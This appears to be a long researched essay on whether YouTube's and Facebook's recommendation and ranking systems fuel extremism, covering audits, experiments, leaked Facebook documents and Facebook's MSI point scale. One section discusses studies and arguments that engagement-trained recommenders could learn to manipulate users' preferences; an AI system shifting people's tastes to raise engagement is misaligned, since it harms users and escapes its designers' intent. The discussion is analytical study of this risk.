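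The experiment began with 120 consecutive videos that a real person had watched between October 2021 and December 2022. Four bots, each logged in to its own Google account, watched the first 60 in the same order, so YouTube's software had the same information about all four. The first bot then watched the person's remaining 60 videos, while the other three followed recommendations for 60 videos instead. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one picked at random from the first 30 sidebar suggestions, and one picked at random from the first 15 videos on the homepage.

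The researchers gave each video a partisan score, based on its channel, and subtracted the score of a recommendation-following bot from the score of the bot that copied the person:

preference = score of the person's own videos − score of the recommended videos

Suppose the person's remaining videos average 0.15 on the right-wing side of the scale and the recommended ones average 0.08. The researchers attribute the difference of 0.07 to the person's own taste. A negative difference would mean that the recommended videos were more partisan than the ones the person chose.

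They did this for 125 people: 32 who watched mainly centrist news and 93 who watched a good deal of far-right material. Far-right histories made up only about 1 per cent of the full sample, so the researchers oversampled them. They classified each person by the first 60 videos alone, so they could not select people based on the experiment's results. Including repetitions, the bots completed 1,304 runs.

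On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the people they had imitated. The gap grew with the person's taste for the far right. In the researchers' statistical model for the top sidebar suggestion, the gap starts at 0.029, rises by 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60 and falls by about 0.001 for each centrist one. Someone with 20 far-right videos and no centrist ones would have a gap of

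0.029 + 20 × 0.003 = 0.089

which is slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisan scores (0.08). For someone with 30 centrist videos and no far-right ones, the gap is roughly zero. It did not change as the bots went further along the chain of recommendations, as it would have if they had been going down a "rabbit hole". The averages conceal a lot of variation, since the model accounts for only about 5 per cent of the differences between individual videos.

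Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a viewer stops watching far-right videos. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Within about 30 videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had never watched far-right videos. The homepage took longer, and a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90 videos. When the bots watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage adjusted even more slowly, but the sidebar took no longer.

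This is the best available test of what the recommender adds to a person's own choices, but the real person whom the bot copies had been using YouTube all along and had presumably followed many of its recommendations. If the recommender helped to form someone's taste for far-right videos in 2017, the method would count that taste as the person's own in 2022. The researchers ran the bots in early 2023, and they say their findings apply only to the period after the 2019 change.

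### Whether the videos change minds

None of these studies measured opinions before and after viewing, but Liu and colleagues did so in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, each person watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four suggestions, watching up to five in total. For half the participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the video they had just watched. The other half were offered two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and participants answered questions about the issue a week before and again straight afterwards.

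The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. The liberal share of the videos chosen fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives and rose by 6 among liberals. Only two effects on opinion could be distinguished from chance, both in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), conservatives who received slanted suggestions ended up 0.03 more conservative than those who received balanced ones, and moderates whose opening video was conservative ended up 0.05 more conservative.

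The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by showing participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase had no detectable effect on their views. Moderates did move slightly towards whichever side they were shown, so the experiment could detect some persuasion.

The results also give mixed support to Tufekci's view that extreme videos keep people watching. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video stayed on the site 7.3 minutes longer when the suggestions were slanted. In another, slanted suggestions led moderates who started with a conservative video to leave 4.9 minutes sooner.

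Twenty-three minutes is a long time for an experiment on persuasion and a very short time compared with years of using YouTube. The suggestions were not personalised either. An average can also conceal a strong effect on a few people. If one viewer in a hundred moved by 0.5, halfway across the scale, and the rest did not move at all, the average change would be 0.005. The first three experiments could reliably detect only changes of 0.02 to 0.04. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects on a small, susceptible group. (An earlier draft, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta, Facebook's owner, among its funding.)

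In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2025) studied viewers over a longer period, without an experiment. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later. One of the questions was whether respondents would support a group that broke the law or used violence for a cause they believed in. The researchers had usable viewing records for 52 people who had become markedly more extreme and 286 who had not. Over the year, the videos watched by the first group contained 6.8 per cent more angry language and 13 per cent more language of grievance.

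That could mean that angry videos radicalise people, but it could equally mean that people choose angry videos because they are becoming angry. The records also don't show a steady descent into angrier videos, since angry language in the videos watched by the more extreme group fell by about 31 per cent between the first and last quarters of the year. The researchers also found that changes in what channels published tended to come before changes in what audiences watched, although for anger the influence ran in both directions among viewers who had become more extreme. If channels do lead audiences, uploaders may matter more than the choice among existing videos, and experiments that keep the stock of videos fixed would miss their influence.

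### The French news section

The most recent audit, *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2026), found a pattern that looks much worse for YouTube. It used more than 12,000 automated sessions in YouTube's French news section during the 12 weeks before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. Each session began with no viewing history. The software played a random video from the section for about five minutes, let four more autoplay, and recorded the recommendations along the way.

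From the first step, the great majority of recommended videos by politicians with a clear party affiliation came from the far left, notably Jean-Luc Mélenchon, or the far right, notably Florian Philippot. Politicians of the centre, moderate left and moderate right hardly appeared. The imbalance persisted in later steps but did not grow much. Traditional news outlets received 28.6 per cent fewer recommendations at the fifth step than at the first, while videos by politicians and independent YouTube creators received 27.5 per cent more.

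The accounts had no history, so viewers' personal tastes cannot explain the imbalance, but the supply of videos might. Figeac and colleagues did not measure how many videos each party had published, and they say they cannot tell whether the ranking reflects the supply or distorts it. They gave political labels only to politicians' own channels, so a television report about a centrist candidate counted as television. A party whose leaders appeared mainly on the evening news would therefore barely appear in the political statistics, even if YouTube recommended those reports constantly. The audit shows that politicians from the extremes dominated the recommendations from politicians' own channels, but it does not show that YouTube's news section as a whole was extreme.

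### Why the findings are compatible

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using different baselines. The counterfactual-bot research compares recommendations with what a particular person would have watched next, whereas the French audit compares political camps with one another. A system that filled 10 per cent of everyone's recommendations with far-right videos would moderate the viewing of someone who would otherwise choose such videos 30 per cent of the time. It would also make the far right highly visible to a newcomer who had never looked for it.

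Automated accounts also accept recommendations that real viewers would skip. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* reproduces both sets of results in a simulation with a single recommender. When simulated users started with one far-right video and clicked at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13 to 17 per cent over 20 steps. There was no such amplification when users followed their own tastes. The model assumes that those tastes never change, so although it shows that the findings can be consistent, it does not establish that YouTube works this way.

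Rare effects are also hard to detect. If recommendations introduced one centrist in a thousand to an extremist channel, this would almost certainly not show up in an experiment with 32 centrists or in the averages from a large panel. YouTube has more than two billion users, and one in a thousand of them is more than two million people.

The largest gap in the evidence is for the years before 2019, when critics made the accusation. Before YouTube changed its recommendation system that year, the system led to far more viewing of borderline videos. Bots sent to YouTube in 2023 cannot test the old system, and nobody outside the company can rebuild it. The Nielsen panel covers the earlier period and counts against mass radicalisation, but it is observational. The claim that YouTube drew large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremism therefore looks wrong for recent years and unproven for 2012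 to 2018. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that YouTube supplied more extremist videos to people who were already interested in them.

### Could a recommender learn to change its users?

A different accusation is that if engineers reward a system for total viewing over months, it might increase viewing by changing people's tastes. YouTube's 2016 model instead estimated how long a person would watch a given video, based on their existing tastes.

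An invented example shows how. Suppose a viewer watches 10 minutes of ordinary news each evening. A partisan video would hold them for only 8 minutes tonight, but would leave them with a taste worth 14 minutes on every later evening. A system that counts only tonight chooses the news. Now let each evening count for γ times as much as the one before, with γ between 0 and 1:

news = 10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10 / (1 − γ)

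partisan = 8 + 14γ + 14γ² + … = 8 + 14γ / (1 − γ)

The partisan video has the higher total whenever γ is greater than 1/3. The calculation doesn't involve politics, so the result would be the same if the new taste were for chess.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the political version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He reasoned that a system rewarded for clicks can get more of them if its users become more predictable, because it can then choose items they are almost sure to click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable than others, so an algorithm could learn to push people towards extremes without any representation of politics or intention to persuade. The argument assumes that recommendations can change people's views, that extreme views make people easier to predict, and that the reward covers a long enough period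 to include the extra clicks. The experiments by Liu and colleagues raise doubts about the first assumption, at least over a single session.

YouTube did adopt a method of this general type. Minmin Chen, Alex Beutel and colleagues at Google described it in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019). REINFORCE is a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. At YouTube the action was recommending a video, and the reward depended on what the user did afterwards. The engineers had to train it on records from older versions of the recommender, which had favoured certain videos, so they reweighted the records to correct for this. If the old system had shown a video to a certain kind of user once in 1,000 times and the new one would show it once in 100, each recorded response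 counted about ten times as much. In a live test, one of their refinements increased viewing time by 0.85 per cent.

The New York Times journalist Kevin Roose (2019) called Reinforce a kind of "long-term addiction machine". But according to the engineers' paper, the system added up rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, which is close to counting tonight alone in the example above. Such a system could learn that one video makes people want to watch five more, but it would not be rewarded for making them more predictable six months later. Reinforce was also only one of several programs that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals. However, engineers also decide which versions of a system to keep. If they keep those that bring people back month after month, they may select for lasting changes in taste that no single version was trained to produce.

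Micah Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, used simulations to study the incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). The simulated users' preferences changed with what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to shift those preferences towards content that made the users easier to satisfy. The researchers then penalised the system for shifting preferences too far from a baseline considered safe, such as how they would have developed without its interference. The penalised system avoided the manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement. This shows that the incentive can have the predicted effect when users respond as the simulation assumes, but it cannot show that YouTube's users respond that way.

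No public field evidence appears to settle the question. The experiment with counterfactual bots found no drift towards extremes over 60 videos, but a bot has no preferences for a recommender to change. Liu and colleagues studied people, but the suggestions they used could not adapt to each person. A direct test would randomly assign users to recommenders with short or long horizons and survey their views over many months. YouTube could run that experiment, but the results it published for Reinforce concern how long people watched.

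## Facebook's feed ranking and group suggestions, 2016 to 2025

Much of what is known about YouTube's internal debates comes from former employees, most of them anonymous. Facebook's debates are better documented because Frances Haugen leaked more than 1,300 internal documents in 2021. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues have since published many of them in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. The collection is selective, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, suggested that it was misleading, as Subramaniam reports in *The big takeaways from the Facebook Papers*. It also mixes test results with individual employees' opinions, but it records what the company's researchers measured and what they told their managers.

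Their warnings concerned two recommenders. One orders the News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open Facebook. The other suggests groups, which are forums for people with a shared interest. In many groups, only members can read the posts.

### The 2018 change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. Until then, product managers had aimed to help people find relevant content. Zuckerberg cited research that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than contact with others, and he said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

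*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a second reason the company had. Comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017, and people were writing fewer posts of their own. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. A data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the decline had "never really figured out why".

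Facebook gave each kind of interaction a number of points and designed the feed to produce as many points as possible. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* gives the fullest version of the 2018 point scale.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare | 5 |
| Comment, message in a group, or reply to a public event | 15 |
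| Comment, message or reshare containing a photo, video or link | 30 |

Facebook gave 30 points to each "significant" comment, message or reshare, according to Hagey and Horwitz. It then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The scale gave no points for friendliness. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of one of his own company's posts, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, and many of the commenters were attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Before any multipliers, and counting every comment and share at the lower rate, the post earned

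16,000 × 15 + 13,000 × 5 = 305,000 points

A post that received only likes would have needed 305,000 of them to match it. The multipliers presumably reduced the value of arguments between strangers, but the formula did not distinguish arguments from conversations. A Facebook researcher wrote in December 2019 that people who commented to complain about a post did not realise that the software would treat the complaint as meaningful engagement and show them more posts like it. Replies on X create the same problem.

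The change worked by Facebook's measures. In tests in August 2018, people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments fell more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many users Facebook surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse.

### Publishers and parties

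Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform", and that junk science and disturbing news were also doing well. He had an obvious stake, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018. But Breitbart lost 46 per cent of its traffic over the same period, so the change did not simply reward provocative publishers.

Facebook's researchers took the complaint seriously. Late in 2018 one of them analysed posts from 14 publishers in "Does Facebook reward outrage" and found that the more negative comments a post attracted, the more often people clicked on its link. A publisher who wanted clicks therefore had little reason to avoid making people angry. The finding doesn't show that the new ranking caused this pattern, because upsetting news may draw both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

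In April 2019 a team of Facebook researchers reported on a trip to the European Union, where they had asked political parties about the new algorithm. The social media managers of one Polish party estimated that their posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative, and they attributed the change to the algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement and that they tried not to make them, but that "ultimately 'you use what works'". The team heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Some parties told Facebook that they had changed their policy positions as well as their tone.

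These people decided what to post, so they were well placed to know why it had changed. But they also had a motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and the 80 per cent figure is one team's estimate. An analysis by the firm Sotrender for the Washington Post, in a story carried by Stars and Stripes (2021), offers a partial check. It found that after 2018, negative posts by Polish parties were more likely to get large numbers of shares, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before. The reward for negativity therefore seems to have increased.

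The parties' own behaviour fits this account less well. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, more than two years before the change. The main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. But Sotrender looked only at official pages, and much of the campaigning took place elsewhere. For example, Law and Justice's attacks on LGBT "ideology" did not appear on its main account.

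Poland's far-right Confederation party had few complaints. It had more Facebook followers than any other party in the country, despite holding only 11 seats in parliament. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran its social media, called the system a "hate algorithm" and thought his party was "good with emotional messages". He credited Facebook with about 70 per cent of the party's success in the 2019 election. The party was formed only in late 2018, so it has no earlier record for comparison.

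In Spain, a digital risk company counted 43 per cent more insults and threats on public pages about politics over the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. Facebook made its change during this constitutional crisis, and a count of this kind can't separate the effects of the two.

The American evidence is mixed. Republican leaders met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain that the change was hurting them. Yet *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that engagement with local Republican parties' pages rose sharply after the change, although local Democratic parties posted more often. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported that articles on abortion, religion and guns were prominent on Facebook and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. It conceded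 that such articles might have become prominent even if the algorithm had not promoted them.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) examines the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, using a sample of 193 million posts from 2012 to 2023. Politics made up about 18 per cent of the posts. Its share rose sharply after the 2018 change, mainly because non-political posts declined. The researchers describe this decline as a loss of visibility, but they counted the posts available from followed pages and could not see the ranked feed. Perhaps pages about cooking or gardening posted less once fewer people saw their posts, while political pages kept posting. If so, the ranking made Facebook more political by discouraging other pages from posting, which nobody at the company seems to have intended.

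### Hostility towards the other side

In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden tested the parties' claim that attacks get the most engagement. They collected about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress, and counted the words in each that referred to the author's own political side or to the other side. Each additional word about the other side was associated with a 67 per cent increase in the odds of a share. This association was much stronger than those for negative words in general or for words expressing moral emotion. On Facebook, words about the other side strongly predicted angry reactions, and words about the author's own side predicted "love" reactions.

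This supports what the Spanish parties told Facebook, but it does not isolate the effect of the ranking. The researchers could count shares only after the platforms had decided how many people would see each post. If the software had given hostile posts a larger audience, some of the additional shares came from that audience. Someone running a party's page has the same incentive to post attacks either way, since the page's statistics show that attacks do well but not why.

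### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016 and was using them in its ranking before the MSI change. From 2017 it counted each reaction as five likes, on the theory that people who chose an emoji felt more strongly than people who tapped "like". The company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that an employee soon warned that favouring controversial posts could lead to more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

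By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, anti-vaccine posts and low-quality news. That July, staff circulated a proposal to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like, or to zero. Managers rejected a worldwide version at the last minute. An employee later explained that "the voice of caution won out" because the company did not want to treat different emotions differently.

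Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages. Merrill and Oremus report that it counted as much as four likes in 2018, one and a half in 2020, and zero from September 2020, when "love" and "sad" rose to two. CBS News cites a memo describing the 2020 cut as going directly from five points to 1.5, so the documents are inconsistent about the weight between 2018 and 2020.

Merrill and Oremus conclude that Facebook had spent three years promoting some of its worst content. Weekly totals suggest a narrower claim. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times in a typical week, "love" 11 billion times and "like" 63 billion times. At five points per emoji reaction and one per like, "angry" would be worth about 2.1 billion points, "love" 55 billion and "like" 63 billion. The extra weight for emoji therefore mostly helped posts that people loved. Angry reactions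 could still make a large difference to an individual post, and the posts they helped were disproportionately the ones that Facebook was trying to restrict.

When Facebook removed the angry reaction from the formula, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not change. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the company changed one part of the formula and observed the result. It also means that, in this case, Facebook had been tolerating the harm without getting more engagement.

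In 2019 another data scientist found a flaw in how the weights interacted with Facebook's safeguards. When the software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. A typical post scored a few hundred points, so halving its score was enough to push it far down the feed. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion points, enough to put them at the top of the feed even after the cut. An employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

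Facebook responded to the reporting on anger by saying it was still working to understand which content gave people bad experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, so that it could show less of it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had a team to deal with this.

### Predicting what happens after a share

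Facebook's researchers traced much of the problem to reshares. They wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster.

Researchers later focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI". It raised a post's score in a user's feed if the software predicted that, should the user share the post, people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it too.

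In an invented example, the software predicts that a friend's photo will earn 0.60 points from the user's own reactions and that a political rumour will earn 0.40. The user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of resharing the photo, and a reshare would lead to 5 points of activity among other people. For the rumour, the chance is 1 in 50 and a reshare would lead to 30 points.

photo = 0.60 + 0.001 × 5 = 0.605

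rumour = 0.40 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.00

The rumour ranks above the photo because the second term counts what the user's friends, and their friends, would do with it. If engineers remove that term, the photo ranks first, with a score of 0.60 to the rumour's 0.40. They can do this without judging whether the rumour is true, or even recognising that it is political.

Early tests showed that reducing the downstream term for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led the team responsible, proposed to Zuckerberg extending it to all content. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was willing to test the idea, but not to launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact", even though MSI was the metric that had produced the problem.

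Restricting the fix to political and health posts was difficult because it required software that could recognise them. Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal plan for a one-month test, notes that the classifier for political content missed a good deal in many countries at high risk of violence. The team therefore planned to remove the downstream term for all content in most of those countries, and to compare this with slowing fast-moving reshares and with demoting reshares two or more steps from the original. The test would cover 4 per cent of users, a quarter of them as a control group. The team considered such changes easier to defend because they altered how posts spread without requiring Facebook to judge each one. A colleague asked whether the supporting data came only from the United States, and was told that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory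 content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. Hagey and Horwitz also mention Myanmar as one of the few countries where Facebook was already making broader changes.

Zuckerberg had limited an earlier proposal in a similar way. In 2017 Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the team working on News Feed quality, wanted to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. A user who reacted to 1,500 posts had far more influence on the ranking than one who reacted to 15, and the most active accounts were also much more partisan than average. Zuckerberg approved the proposal, called "Sparing Sharing", but cut its strength by 80 per cent, according to *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020). Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, later said he had been concerned for publishers who simply had enthusiastic followers.

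*Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) cites an August 2019 post about an update that would have favoured news sources that users trusted. Facebook dropped its plan to reduce low-quality news because it expected accusations of bias against conservatives. The company has denied withholding changes because of their effect on any one party.

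### Facebook's defence of the ranking change

A Facebook spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff in the autumn of 2021, argued that polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before social media and had fallen in several countries where many people use it. The memo said the company had made the 2018 change because of research into well-being. It acknowledged that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but said hate speech made up only about 0.05 per cent of what people saw. Zuckerberg added that Facebook had no financial reason to make people angry, because advertisers do not want to appear next to angry content.

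The historical argument is a good one against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of American polarisation, but it is consistent with the researchers' report that parties and publishers had become more negative because the new ranking rewarded them for it. The figure for hate speech does not refute that report either, because an attack on a political opponent is usually not hate speech and breaks no rule. Zuckerberg's point about advertisers is fair but incomplete. The 2018 change was meant to raise interaction, and staff doubted that the effects were good for the business in the long run. One internal report compared the content to fast food, which people would eventually learn to avoid.

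### The 64 per cent

Facebook's researchers had found before the MSI change that group suggestions were helping extremist groups grow. In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, gave a presentation on large political groups in Germany. More than a third of them contained extremist content, much of it racist, conspiratorial or pro-Russian, and a few very active members had a disproportionate influence on them. Lee concluded that "our recommendation systems grow the problem". She reported that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mostly the features "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

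This is probably the most quoted number in the whole debate about Facebook, and it lacks a baseline. To know whether the software favoured extremist groups, one would need to compare it with the figure for other groups:

relative reliance = share of extremist-group joins from suggestions / share of all group joins from suggestions

Suggestions led to 64 per cent of joins to extremist groups, but nobody has published the comparable figure for Facebook groups in general. If suggestions also led to 64 per cent of joins to other groups, such as those for gardeners or parents, the software treated extremist groups like any others. If the general figure was 32 per cent, extremist groups relied on suggestions twice as much as usual, and if it was 80 per cent, they relied on them less. A rough comparison for YouTube suggests that extreme videos relied on recommendations less than most videos did.

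Nor does the figure mean that 64 per cent of those who joined would otherwise have stayed away. Some would have found the group through a search or a friend. It doesn't show that joining changed anyone's views, and since the presentation was about Germany, it is unclear how far the number applied elsewhere. (Other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem was not unique to Germany.)

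The missing baseline weakens the claim that the software favored extremist groups, but it matters much less to the claim that Facebook was recruiting members for them, which it was. Facebook would not be excused even if its suggestions led to the same share of joins in other kinds of groups. Facebook could also see from the figure where to intervene, because its own suggestions were the last step before most of these joins.

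Facebook would not say how it had dealt with the problem described in the presentation. A spokeswoman told Horwitz and Seetharaman that it was "not the same company" as in 2016. Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president of integrity, replied in more detail in *Investments to Fight Polarization*. He accused the Wall Street Journal of ignoring dozens of changes the company had made, and said that Facebook no longer suggested groups that repeatedly broke its rules or shared posts that fact-checkers had rated false.

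### "Carol" and the other test accounts

By then Facebook had made groups more prominent. Outside critics had warned against this. The Markup quotes Frederic Filloux, editor of the newsletter Monday Note, who predicted in 2018 that giving groups more weight could "backfire terribly" by keeping people in silos. In 2019 Zuckerberg redesigned the app around groups, calling them its new "heart". He said the company had spent six months making sure it would not promote groups devoted to conspiracy theories or dubious medical advice, but that "if people really seek it out on their own, fine."

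That June a Facebook researcher tested what the site recommended to a new user. The researcher created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother aged 41, and followed a few well-known pages, including those of Fox News and Donald Trump. Within a day the recommended pages had become more polarising, according to Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon*. Within two days they included one devoted to QAnon.

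Researchers ran two other test accounts that year. One, a liberal named "Karen Jones", began to see memes about "Moscow Mitch", a nickname critics gave the Republican senator Mitch McConnell for blocking election security bills. The other, set up as a user in India, filled with violent images connected with the border clashes with Pakistan. The researcher who ran it wrote that they had seen more pictures of dead people in three weeks than in their entire life.

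All three accounts engaged only with what Facebook recommended, so they have the same weakness as the automated accounts on YouTube. A real user in Carol's place might have ignored the QAnon page. Three accounts are also too few to show how common such recommendations were, and an insulting nickname for a senator is not a left-wing equivalent of QAnon. But Carol reached QAnon in two days from pages that millions of ordinary conservatives follow, without searching for anything extreme. That is hard to reconcile with what Zuckerberg had said, that people would have to seek such material out.

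A Facebook spokesperson told CNN that this was "a study of one hypothetical user", but also called it a good example of the research that improves Facebook's systems. The spokesperson said it had helped the company decide to remove QAnon from the platform.

### The end of political group suggestions

In August 2020 Facebook's data scientists examined the most active American groups on politics and related issues. About 70 of the top 100 failed the company's own standards for recommendation because of hate, misinformation, bullying or harassment. One group, which the researchers suspected of ties to Macedonia, gained more than a million members within two months. Another claimed to be run by Trump supporters but belonged to people the researchers called "financially motivated Albanians". *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued 'Groups,' Now Plans Overhaul* (Horwitz, 2021) reports that managers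 asked how restrictions would affect growth, and that the policy team was reluctant to act against prominent conservative groups.

Before the November election, Facebook temporarily stopped suggesting political groups. It also limited how many people a member could invite each day, and stopped showing previews of a group's posts in the feeds of people who had been invited but had not joined. Administrators had been able to send thousands of invitations a day, so suggestions were only one of the tools that had helped groups grow.

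In the weeks after the election, a group called "Stop the Steal", which organised protests against the result, reached 361,000 members in less than 24 hours without promotion from Facebook's algorithms. Facebook then took it down. People were looking for the group and telling one another about it, and its message already had an audience. Facebook's earlier suggestions may have helped to build the networks through which news of the group spread, but there is no direct evidence of this.

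After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook made its ban on suggesting political and health groups permanent. It also stopped suggesting any group less than 21 days old, so it no longer had to decide whether very new groups were political. According to Tech Policy Press, the company had struggled to make that judgement, and many neighbourhood groups had become political during the protests over the killing of George Floyd.

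Rosen said the new rules were not an admission that the old ones had been too loose. He told Horwitz that several years earlier people might not have been using groups in the same way. Almost five years earlier, Lee's presentation had described extremist groups, a core of hyperactive members and the role of suggestions.

### Less politics, then more

Facebook began reducing political content in the feed before the 2020 election, but did not announce all of the changes. A confidential report in January 2020 warned that many users associated Facebook with exhaustion, stress and anger, and that some blamed it for lost friendships. In January 2021 Zuckerberg told investors that people did not want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience. The next month the company announced tests that would show less politics to a small percentage of users in countries including the United States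 and Canada. That August it said it would give less weight to predictions of how likely someone was to comment on or share political posts. It had given comments and shares more weight three years earlier. Backstrom said the disadvantages of ranking by engagement now outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in late 2021, applied the reduction worldwide by July 2022 and later stopped the feed from showing several political posts in a row. On 7 January 2025, it announced that it was ending the policy.

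Talaga and colleagues examined both decisions using 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and, for comparison, nearly 400,000 posts by 21 other pages, such as Walmart's and the National Football League's. They had no data on how many people saw each post, so they used reactions as a stand-in. These averages come from their statistical model, which allows for differences between outlets.

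| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 to April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

The researchers report a fall of 78 per cent, from 2,397 to 520. The figure of 2,397 comes from the period of the 2020 election and the early pandemic, when interest in news was unusually strong. Measured from the quieter period before that, the fall is about two thirds. Both falls are much larger than the change in reactions that followed the 2018 update.

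News organisations did not post less during these years, and reactions to the other pages rose by 78 per cent. The researchers use those pages to estimate what would have happened to news without the policy. This probably exaggerates the effect, because space in a feed is limited and the other pages' posts gain when they replace demoted news stories. But the two largest drops coincided with steps Meta had announced, and visits to the outlets' own websites did not fall in the same way, which makes the decline hard to explain without the ranking.

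Meta had said it was reducing political content, but the reduction affected news in general, including the most reliable outlets. Unreliable outlets, which used to get the most reactions around elections, lost the most, and for a time all three quality groups got similar numbers of reactions. Zaman and colleagues, by contrast, found only a small effect from the 2021 reduction. Their data cover what was published by pages that users followed, which a demotion in the feed would not directly change.

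Reactions to news then almost doubled. The increase went to outlets of low and medium quality, not to the most reliable ones. Meta's reversal could explain the increase, although the model's estimated turning point is around 9 December 2024, four weeks before the announcement, and the margin of error only just includes the announcement date. Donald Trump also returned to office in January 2025, and the data end on 13 February. Talaga and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the new policy from that of the news itself, and they did not study whether the reduction or its reversal changed anyone's opinions.

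## Facebook in Myanmar

The gravest accusation against any recommendation system is that Facebook's helped spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar. An estimated 10,000 Rohingya died in military operations in 2016 and 2017. People had been spreading hatred of them on Facebook for years, and the company has admitted that it did too little about it. It is much less certain that Facebook's ranking made the hatred spread further. No public study appears to have compared what people in Myanmar saw with what a chronological feed would have shown them.

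### A country that came online through Facebook

In 2009 fewer than 1 per cent of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or internet access at home. The country began to open up in 2011 after decades of military rule, and access grew very quickly once the government let private companies compete in the telephone market. By January 2018 Facebook had about 20 million users in a population of some 53 million, according to *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). The country had roughly the same number of internet users.

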